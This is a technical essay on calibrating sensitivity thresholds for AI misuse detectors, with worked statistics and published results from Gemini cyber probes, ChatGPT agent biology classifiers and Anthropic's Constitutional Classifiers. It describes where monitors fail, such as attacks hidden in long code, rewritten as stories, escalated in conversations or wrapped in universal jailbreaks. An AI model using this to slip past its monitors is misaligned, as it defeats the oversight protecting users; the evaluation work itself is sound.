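The binomial rule is the core of one approach to Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps the more serious error below a bound with high probability while making the other error as small as possible. Tong and colleagues call their version an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores. It holds back half of the cases in the important class, trains on the remaining data, and sets the threshold on the held-back cases.

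Tong and colleagues also give 59 as the minimum number of cases for 95% sensitivity at 95% confidence, but they swap the minimums for two other targets. The correct figures are 29 cases for 90% sensitivity at 95% confidence, and 45 for 95% sensitivity at 90% confidence. In one of their examples, on state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations were real cases. Half of those went into training, leaving 30 to set the threshold. For analysts who want a false-positive rate of no more than 40%, they suggest a sensitivity of at least 80%, at 90% confidence. That is well below 95%, even though it allows a false-positive rate that would make a detector useless on chatbot traffic.

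Wilks used sorted values in the same way in 1941, according to Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026) in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*. They propose a Bayesian alternative whose coverage stayed near the stated confidence in simulations, even with fewer observations than Wilks's method needs. But they prove its validity only for large samples, so an operator with 30 cases would be relying on the simulations.

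Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, makes a weaker promise. It bounds the expected error, which is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. For missed cases, the operator uses the highest threshold that satisfies

(known cases missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 1 − *s*

The extra 1 allows for the next case, which might also be a miss. With 100 cases and a target of 95%, the detector may miss four, since 5/101 is just under 5%. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest score.

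Suppose 100 operators have the same detector and each draws its own 100 cases. If they all use conformal risk control, their average sensitivity is 95.05%. About 56 of them reach 95%, and the other 44 fall short, including about two with a sensitivity below 90%. If they all use the umbrella algorithm, about 96 reach 95% and the average sensitivity is 98%, but this extra safety brings more false alarms.

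A single threshold can fall short of its target even when the method used to set it meets the target on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images of gut polyps to set a threshold at which software would miss no more than 10% of each polyp's pixels on average, then tested it on 781 other images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean miss rate was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so a large minority of the splits must have missed more than 10%.

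The average guarantee needs fewer cases, 19 for a sensitivity of 95% and 99 for a sensitivity of 99%. But one in 20 operators that set a threshold on 19 cases would have a true sensitivity below about 85%. An average can be good enough for a company that runs many detectors, each with its own calibration set, and cares about the total number of misses. An operator that sets one threshold for suicide risk and keeps it for a year depends on a single calibration set, so the high-probability guarantee suits it better.

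The two methods pick their thresholds from different positions in the same sorted list of scores, so it is easy to convert between them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that an operator can obtain a high-probability guarantee from the conformal method by requiring a higher average sensitivity. In the example with 100 cases, requiring an average of 98% sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, as the binomial rule does.

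Both methods also require an error that cannot increase when the threshold falls. Missed cases meet this condition, but timing errors may not. The misuse-monitoring benchmark credits a detector only if its first flag comes within a certain window, and lowering the threshold can make that flag premature. Angelopoulos (2026) extends the average guarantee to errors of this kind in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*.

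### Where the known cases come from

Both guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. The average guarantee requires the known cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The high-probability guarantee also requires the cases to be independent draws from the same population. Messages from the same conversation, like many of the unsafe ones in MindGuard's test set, are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of separate cases. An operator can avoid most of this problem by counting conversations or people instead of messages, but will then have fewer cases.

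The ideal calibration set would be a random sample of real cases from live traffic. But at a base rate of 0.05%, people would have to label about 118,000 random messages to find 59 cases, so operators are likely to use past incidents, red-team attempts (in which testers try to provoke a harmful outcome) and synthetic dialogues instead. The 95% then applies to cases like those.

Past incidents are real cases, but the operator knows only about those that somebody reported or an earlier detector flagged. Suppose the earlier detector caught 80% of cases, and the calibration set consists entirely of those. A new detector that catches 95% of cases like these might catch none of the other 20%, which would make its true sensitivity 76%. This gap is most likely if the new detector resembles the old one, since both will tend to miss the same cases.

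Red-team attempts can include harms that have not happened yet, but it is hard to predict whether a threshold based on them will be too high or too low. Testers who disguise their requests well may produce lower scores than ordinary users would, which leads to a low threshold and many false alarms. But if testers all use the same few tricks, the operator has little evidence about other tricks.

The operator can easily generate 299 synthetic dialogues, or 10,000. Using more of them makes the operator more certain about the detector's sensitivity to synthetic dialogues, but not about its sensitivity to dialogues written by people. The two sensitivities can differ widely, as they did for Llama Guard 3. The labels can also be synthetic. In the misuse-monitoring benchmark, language models wrote the conversations, and a language model judged where the harm occurred in each one.

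Bista and colleagues give a formula for how much error rates can rise when future cases differ from the calibration cases. They apply conformal prediction to false positives, but the same argument works for missed cases. Suppose that no kind of case has a share of future cases more than ε above its share of the population from which the calibration cases came. The average miss rate can then exceed its limit by at most ε. With a target of 95% and an ε of 10 percentage points, the operator can count on an average sensitivity of only 85%. Nobody knows ε in practice, but it is a warning sign if a simple classifier can easily tell the two sources of cases apart. In the study by Bista and colleagues, a classifier that looked only at words identified which public collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. Such differences may not affect the detector's scores, so they are only a reason to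 investigate.

Pooling the sources can hide low sensitivity on one of them. Suppose an operator combines 100 past incidents with 900 synthetic dialogues and sets a 95% target at 95% confidence. The binomial rule lets the detector miss 38 of the 1,000 cases, and all 38 could be past incidents. The detector would then catch only 62% of the incidents, even though the pooled figure met the target. To prevent this, the operator can apply the rule to each source separately and use the lowest resulting threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that separate thresholds give the average guarantee within each group. Under the binomial rule, each group needs at least 59 cases of its own, which may be hard to find for past incidents. Even a well-chosen set of cases becomes outdated as users and attackers change.

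### Ties and yes-or-no judges

The binomial rule still holds when several cases have the same score. The detector flags every item at the threshold, so ties can only make sensitivity higher than the rule guarantees. They can also add many false alarms, because the detector flags every harmless item with that score too.

Language-model judges give many inputs the same score. Bista and colleagues asked two models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, whereas a small classifier trained for the task produced 1,176. The goal was a false-positive rate of at most 1%. For GPT-4o, the conformal method chose a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 56%. A lower threshold had a sensitivity of 89%, but its false-positive rate was 1.5%. With so few distinct scores, the operator couldn't get close to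 1%. Similarly, an operator with a sensitivity target might have to choose a threshold that overshoots it, and accept far more false alarms than the target itself requires.

A judge that answers only yes or no is the extreme case, because it has no threshold between flagging every "yes" and flagging everything. Suppose it answers yes for 97 of 100 known cases. The second-lowest score is then a "no", so an operator that follows the binomial rule would have to flag all its traffic. The only useful option is to flag just the "yes" items, and the 100 cases then support a sensitivity of only 92.4% at 95% confidence.

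An operator can often get a finer score than the judge's answer itself. Before it answers, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all the ways to say yes by the total for yes and no together. This gives a continuous score that the operator can sort, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. For judges that give a grade, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average of all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than the single most likely grade, largely because the most likely grade produced more ties.

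Without access to the probabilities, the operator can run the judge several times with some randomness and use the share of yes answers as the score. Ten runs give 11 possible scores. If the judge has a 20% chance of answering yes to a hard case, a single run will probably miss it, but flagging any item with at least one yes in ten runs will catch it 89% of the time. That threshold also flags a harmless item 9.6% of the time if the judge has a 1% chance of answering yes to it, so the operator still has to measure the false-positive rate. Repeated runs don't help with cases where the judge always answers no. The operator has to fix the number of runs before calibration because it is part of the detector.

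Averaging works for numerical scores too. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, a single run produced 33 different scores and the average of three runs produced 105. Sensitivity rose from 28.5% to 73.2% at nearly the same false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Averaging required three times as many model calls, which matters for a detector that reads every message.

An operator could instead break ties at random by flagging only some of the tied inputs. This takes no extra resources and brings the detector closer to the target. But Bista and colleagues point out that the same input may then get a different decision each time. Two users in crisis could write the same words, and the detector would flag only one of them.

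## How high should the required sensitivity be?

The procedure for setting a threshold works equally well for a target of 90%, 95% or 99%, so the operator has to choose the target on other grounds. That choice determines how many false alarms the operator will accept to catch one more real case.

### The price implied by a target

Suppose the detector in the 10-million-message example can also run at a sensitivity of 90% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Raising the sensitivity to 95% increases the false-positive rate to 1%. The operator finds 250 more cases and gets about 70,000 more false alarms, or 280 for each additional case. The change is worthwhile only if missing one case is at least as bad as raising 280 false alarms.

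| Change in sensitivity | Additional cases caught | Additional false alarms | False alarms per additional case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% to 90% | 500 | 19,990 | 40 |
| 90% to 95% | 250 | 69,965 | 280 |
| 95% to 99% | 200 | 399,800 | 2,000 |

An operator who picks 95% from these four settings therefore acts as if a miss costs between 280 and 2,000 false alarms. If it really thinks a miss is worth 100, it should have stopped at 90%. The general formula is

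price = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (rise in false-positive rate / rise in sensitivity)

Because of the first factor, meeting the same target produces more false alarms per extra case caught when the harm is rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a fifth of its figure for suicide. If a psychosis detector had exactly the same error rates, raising its sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add 1,400 false alarms per extra case caught instead of 280. A company that requires 95% for every harm is therefore accepting a different number of false alarms per extra case for each harm.

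Whether 280 flags per additional case is too many depends on what each flag triggers. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, for example, each additional case requires more than nine hours of reading.

### From costs to a threshold

An operator who can put a price on a miss can skip the target and derive the threshold directly. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a real case instead of catching it, and C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless item instead of leaving it alone. If an item has a probability *p* of being a real case, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and not flagging it costs *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

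*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as harmful as 280 false alarms, the operator should flag every message with at least a 1 in 281 (0.36%) chance of being a real case. Medical decisions usually use much higher thresholds. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

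The rule needs true probabilities, which many detectors don't produce. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and harmless messages, and its probabilities are correct for that mix. A message with a 0.36% chance of being real in live traffic would get a score of about 88%. An operator who set the threshold at a score of 0.36% would flag far too many messages.

If the scores are not probabilities, the operator can use the ROC curve instead. Lowering the threshold slightly saves base rate × rise in sensitivity × C_FN per item, and costs (1 − base rate) × rise in false-positive rate × C_FP. It is worth doing as long as

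rise in sensitivity / rise in false-positive rate ≥ ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. If the base rate is 0.05% and we accept up to 280 false positives per additional harm caught, the right side is 7.1, so each additional percentage point of false positive rate must add at least 7.1 percentage points of sensitivity. In the example, the slope is 50 between 80% and 90% sensitivity, 7.1 between 90% and 95%, and 1 between 95% and 99%.

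The same detector can serve a cost rule or a sensitivity target, with only the cutoff changing. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists several goals that have the same best strategy, including minimizing false positives at a fixed sensitivity and minimizing expected cost. That strategy is to flag the items whose results are most typical of real cases relative to harmless ones.

Some popular formulas for choosing a threshold imply a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even though they don't state one. Youden's index, which is common in medicine, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. People often describe it as treating both errors equally, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only if half of the population has the disease. In general, the index counts a miss as equal to (1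 − base rate) / base rate false alarms, which is 1,999 in the suicide example. It therefore scores the 95% and 99% settings equally, because the difference between them is also 1,999 false alarms per case. Smits objects that the base rate shouldn't change how harmful we consider a miss. The index gives a miss more weight when the disease is rarer, but an oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer more serious in women just because fewer of them have it.

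### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, uses the same price to compare whole detectors. The operator first chooses a threshold probability *p*_t, the lowest probability of harm at which it would want to act. For *n* items,

net benefit = cases caught / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *p*_t / (1 − *p*_t)

The last factor equals C_FP / C_FN, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of caught cases. The next table does not divide by *n*, so it shows the total net benefit for all 10 million messages, measured in caught cases.

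| Setting | If a miss costs 100 false alarms | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% sensitivity | 3,900 | 3,990 | 3,998 |
| 90% | 4,200 | 4,470 | 4,494 |
| 95% | 3,751 | 4,650 | 4,730 |
| 99% | −48 | 4,450 | 4,850 |
| Flag everything | −94,950 | −4,995 | 3,001 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best setting depends on the price. At a price of 100, running the detector at 99% sensitivity finds 4,950 of the 5,000 cases but is slightly worse than having no detector.

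A decision curve plots net benefit against *p*_t and compares the detector with flagging everything and flagging nothing. The range of *p*_t has to fit the problem. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which demonstrates its method on screening for opioid misuse, plots 5% to 50%. At 5%, a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, and at 50% it counts as much as one. The curve for a detector of suicidal messages has to extend well below 1%.

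### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

Google DeepMind has published a rare example of a developer explicitly weighing the two errors. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. For comparison, they gave three Gemini models written instructions to classify the same prompts. These models answer yes or no, so there is no threshold to set.

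The test used nine kinds of prompt. Four are harmless:

- short prompts unrelated to security (33,132 in the test set);
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked;
- longer conversations about security that never become malicious;
- coding requests padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words (812).

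The other five are attacks:

- short requests, such as how to carry out a particular kind of database attack (918);
- requests placed before, after or among long stretches of code (436 in all, once the team had removed 1,711 that overlapped with training data);
- conversations that start innocently and escalate (320);
- short attacks modified with publicly known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards (17,108);
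- short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story (431).

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. They gave each miss rate a weight of 5. They weighted false-positive rates at 2 on the harmless security prompts, which the paper calls hard negatives, and at 50 on ordinary traffic, because they could accept an occasional flag on a security question but wanted almost none on ordinary prompts.

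The team chose the thresholds on a validation set that contained only two of the nine kinds, the short ordinary prompts and the short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore did not affect the thresholds, and the results on the other seven kinds show how well a threshold set on short prompts works on other inputs. Even the ordinary prompts differed, because none of the validation prompts involved coding and all of the test prompts did. The table compares three probes with two of the judges.

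| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Security, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Security, conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
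| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The probes differ most on long prompts. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a one-line attack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the result. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others but still misses 88% of these attacks. The selected probe, which the team used for its further experiments, takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It misses only 3%, without having seen any long prompts in training. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22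 times as much compute. Another design caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

At a single threshold, the selected probe has a sensitivity of 91% on short attacks, 97% on long ones, 74% on conversations and 58% on rewritten attacks. If Google had required 95% sensitivity on short attacks, that would not have guaranteed 95% on the other kinds. The comparison of weighted errors is less certain, because Kramár and colleagues report wide, overlapping error bars for many of the methods.

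The published weighted errors also don't match the stated weights. With the stated weight of 5 on each miss rate, the weighted error for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 3.1%, not the published 2.0%. A weight of 2 reproduces the published figures for all five classifiers in the table, to within rounding. The classifiers rank in the same order with either weight.

### Weights on rates are not costs of events

The weights of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic apply to error rates, which are shares of groups of very different sizes. The weights therefore don't imply that a single false alarm is ten times as bad as a single missed attack.

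If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. Lowering the miss rate by one percentage point then catches one more attack, while lowering the false-positive rate by one point avoids about 10,000 false alarms. With a weight of 5 on the miss rate and 50 on the false-positive rate, one point on the miss rate is worth a tenth of a point on the false-positive rate, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. With the same weights, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 10,000 at 1 in 100,000.

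An operator can avoid this confusion by putting the base rate into the formula. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, which evaluates tuberculosis tests for cattle, picks the cutoff that minimises

(C_FN / C_FP) × base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The cost ratio here refers to individual animals, so it keeps its meaning when the disease becomes rarer.

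The weight of 2 for security questions has a similar problem. If these questions make up 1% of traffic, applying that weight to their error rate makes each wrongly flagged security question count about four times as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt, which is the opposite of what the team intended. The problem affects the published comparison of detectors but not the thresholds.

Kramár and colleagues had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this values a miss at about 200 false alarms. They found the resulting miss rates extremely high and changed the weight to 5. For the selected design, the appendix allows a comparison:

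| Weight on misses | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in conversations missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 39.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

At the assumed base rate, the higher weight adds roughly 600 false alarms for each additional short attack it catches. That is too many if a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, but acceptable if it is as bad as 1,000. Both settings are therefore consistent with the trade-offs they imply between misses and false alarms.

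The choice of weights also affects which detector looks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error of 16 classifiers when misses have a weight of 5, but ranks eighth of 15, behind several probes, when they have a weight of 1. Its answers are the same in both rankings.

The team also tried hard limits on false-positive rates but found them too confusing, because a tiny change in a rate could make the metric jump. For an automated search for new probe designs, the team minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false positives and 4 on misses. If a probe misses 10% of attacks, catching more improves its score only when its false-positive rate is below 0.2%. The weights set a ratio between the two error rates without estimating how much harm a missed attack does.

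### Should the target be fixed?

Any sensitivity target implies a ratio for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which is a reason to choose the ratio openly and derive the sensitivity from it. The best argument against doing so is that people will not agree on the ratio. Smits accepts that it is hard to determine exactly how bad each error is, but thinks a rough sense of which matters more is enough. For rare harms it probably isn't. Everyone agrees that missing a suicidal user is worse than showing a needless banner, but someone who holds that view could think it 100 times worse or 5,000 times worse, and those ratios lead to sensitivities of 90% and 99%.

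A fixed minimum is also easier to audit. An outsider with a fresh set of labelled cases can count how many the detector flags and apply the binomial rule. To audit a threshold set by weighing misses against false alarms, the outsider would also need to know the base rate and the relative weight given to each kind of error. OpenAI expects that its base-rate estimates may change materially, and if the base rate halves, the number of false alarms accepted per case caught doubles at a given operating point.

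Third, a fixed minimum makes it harder to lower sensitivity without anyone noticing. Users complain about false alarms, but most misses go unseen, so a team that is free to adjust the weights will mostly face pressure to reduce false alarms. Kramár and colleagues changed their weighting to favor sensitivity and reported the change, but a developer could as easily give misses less weight after a month of complaints. With a published minimum of 95%, the developer would have to meet it or announce a change.

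The main argument against a fixed sensitivity target is that it ignores the burden of alarms. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes a threshold probability derived from gains and losses as a personal threshold that the decision maker chooses independently of the model. With a sensitivity target, the number of false alarms the operator must accept depends on the model, and it can be absurdly high. The winning software in the RARE25 endoscopy challenge reached the required 90% sensitivity only by flagging about a quarter of all normal images. A fixed target can also be too low. If a developer improves its detector, an operator with a 95% target will use the whole improvement to reduce false alarms, even if the operator could now reach 98% with a number of false alarms it would gladly accept.

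A sensitivity target also doesn't account for how much the response to a flag helps. C_FN is how much worse it is to miss a case than to catch it, and this difference may be small. Suppose an alert helps only one in ten of the people it correctly identifies. Then 280 false alarms per additional case caught become 2,800 per additional person helped. The operator might do more good by improving the response than by raising the sensitivity.

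For weapons, the value of catching a single message is particularly unclear. In a safeguards plan, Anthropic expects the people it is most worried about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If a detector caught only half of such queries, and its errors were independent, the chance of missing 24 in a row would be about 1 in 17 million. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a jailbreak that works once will often work again. Anthropic is therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. A detector could meet a 95% target for individual messages and still miss every message from a user who has found such a jailbreak.

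Operators should still set a required sensitivity, but these objections are reasons to choose it more carefully. An operator can roughly estimate the harm from missed cases and from false alarms, and use those estimates to find a defensible range for how many false alarms to accept per additional harm caught. It can then set a minimum sensitivity that keeps this ratio within the range, and publish the ratio. If a change in the detector or the base rate later moves the ratio outside the range, the operator can publicly reconsider the minimum.

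### Targets and results in developers' documents

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025 gives an explicit target. The product used two detectors in sequence to stop help with biological weapons. A fast classifier identified content about biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which checked whether it was dangerous. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content in a representative sample of its traffic. The classifier achieved a sensitivity of 96.0% with a precision of 73.7%.

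The 95% target thus applies to recognising a topic rather than danger. A high sensitivity makes sense at this stage because a false alarm only means that a second model reads the text, which takes little compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same reason for allowing more false positives in the first stage of its system.

The second model, which can block an answer, had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI says it tested the model on challenging examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, all labelled by biology experts. The model probably performs better on typical dangerous requests, but someone determined to get a weapon is not a typical user. A LessWrong post, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, calls the safeguards moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may well have more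 success. Multiplying 96.0% by 83.8% would not give the sensitivity of the whole system, because the two figures come from different samples.

Other published figures measure how often the chatbot itself refuses, so they don't show how many cases a separate detector would catch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which could serve either research or harm. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 94.3% and 91.1%. The share of benign requests that the model refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in one test, and at most 1% when a jailbreak accompanied them.

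| System | Stated rule | Published result | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, first stage | At least 95% sensitivity | 96.0% sensitivity, 73.7% precision | Recognising biology content |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, second stage | High sensitivity over precision, no figure | 83.8% sensitivity, 64.7% precision | Recognising dangerous biology content, on hard examples |
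| Kramár and colleagues, selected cyber probe | Weights of 5, 2 and 50 | 91% sensitivity on short attacks, 58% on rewritten ones | Recognising requests for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not a detector | 99.8% safe responses to severe requests | The model's own responses on biology |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Not a detector | 0% to 1% of harmful requests answered | The model's own refusals |

Anthropic has justified a threshold by the consequences of errors, without publishing a sensitivity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. False alarms also did limited harm, since a less capable model, Opus 5, answered the blocked queries instead.

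In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses and retrained it, which reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. Without sensitivity figures from before and after the update, outsiders can't tell whether the reduction came entirely from a better classifier or partly from missing dangerous requests more often.

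## How are the false alarms handled?

At a sensitivity of 95%, the detector in the 10-million-message example raises 99,950 false alarms. An operator can remove most of them by running a second detector on the flagged messages. The operator can then have people check the remaining messages, and can choose a response mild enough to be acceptable when a message has still been flagged wrongly.

### Two detectors in sequence

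In a cascade, each detector examines only what the previous one passed on. The first stage processes all the traffic, so it has to use little compute per item. The second stage processes much less, so it can be slower and more accurate.

Suppose the first stage has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the second has a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on the messages it receives.

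| | Real cases | Harmless messages | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.05% |
| Passed on by stage one | 4,950 | 999,500 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by stage two | 4,752 | 4,998 | 48.7% |

The overall rates are the products of the two stages' rates. Sensitivity is 0.99 × 0.96, or 95.0%, and the false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.005, or 0.05%. The cascade catches as many cases as the single detector but produces a twentieth as many false alarms, so precision rises from 4.5% to 49%.

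*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, explains the gain through likelihood ratios. A stage's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is 9.9 for the first stage here and 192 for the second. When a stage flags a message, the odds that the message is a real case are multiplied by that stage's ratio. The odds start at 1 to 1,999 and rise to 9.9 × 192 / 1,999 = 0.95 after both stages, or 95 real cases for every 100 false alarms.

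The second stage can never recover a case that the first one missed. In the example, stage one misses 50 cases and stage two misses 198. If stage one had a sensitivity of 96%, stage two would need 99% for the cascade to reach 95%. If stage one had 94%, the cascade could not reach 95% with any second stage. Operators therefore set the first threshold very low and accept extra runs of the second detector.

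An operator can calibrate the whole cascade with the binomial rule by fixing the first threshold on separate data, running the known cases through both stages, and giving the lowest possible score to any case that stage one misses. With 100 known cases, a 95% target and 95% confidence, the rule allows one miss. If stage one misses one case, stage two has to flag the other 99. If stage one misses two, the cascade can't meet the target under this rule at any stage-two threshold.

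The multiplication is valid only if stage two's rates are measured on the items that stage one passes on. The harmless messages among them are the ones that look most like real cases, so stage two will usually flag a larger share of them than of ordinary harmless traffic. If the stage-two detector flags 0.5% of all harmless messages, or 49,975, and every one of those also gets past stage one, its false-positive rate on what it receives is 5%, not 0.5%, and the cascade's precision is under 9%. Stage two's sensitivity may be higher on the messages it receives than on all harmful messages, because stage one has already dropped some of the hardest cases.

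*Agentic Security* warns that the second stage adds little if it uses the same model as the first with a different prompt, because the two stages tend to fail on the same inputs. In the example, if stage two repeated stage one's mistake on 5% of the harmless messages it received, false alarms would rise from about 5,000 to about 55,000.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for a cascade that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), had no cascade. It used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model wrote them. A language model generated the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

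The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in practice. However, in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of red-teaming, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

For an improved version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives below fixed ceilings on two public sets of prompts. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

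In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to circumvent but used 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. The cascade combines both ways of setting a threshold, with something close to a sensitivity target at the first stage and an alarm budget at the second.

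The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it read all the traffic. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it uses activations that the protected model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of their scores.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
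| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The two-stage cascade was about as robust as the single classifier and used less than a fifth of the compute, although a more efficient second-stage model accounts for a threefold reduction by itself.

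The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is weak. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which worked on only some of the eight questions. If they had found serious jailbreaks at the same rate as for the two-stage cascade, they would still have found one or none in that many attempts about half the time. The two-stage cascade also held up better in the bounty programme than against outside experts, who found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

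There is better evidence that the probe and the second classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, and combining them blocked more attacks than combining the external pair. This fits the warning in *Agentic Security* about stages that share errors. However, the team tuned each combination's weights on the same attacks used for the test, so the results are probably too favorable.

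The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is not comparable to the 0.38% from 2025, though Cunningham and colleagues contrast the two. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. By this comparison, the final system refuses about a third less traffic than the older design, but more than the plain two-stage cascade.

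The 0.05% is also a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may be real attempts to get help with a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many were harmful. If the system caught every real attempt, a fifth of its flags would be correct at a rate of one attempt per 10,000 exchanges, and a fiftieth at one per 100,000. In the 10-million-message example, the cascade flags almost 0.1% of messages, almost twice its false-positive rate of 0.05%.

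### The review queue

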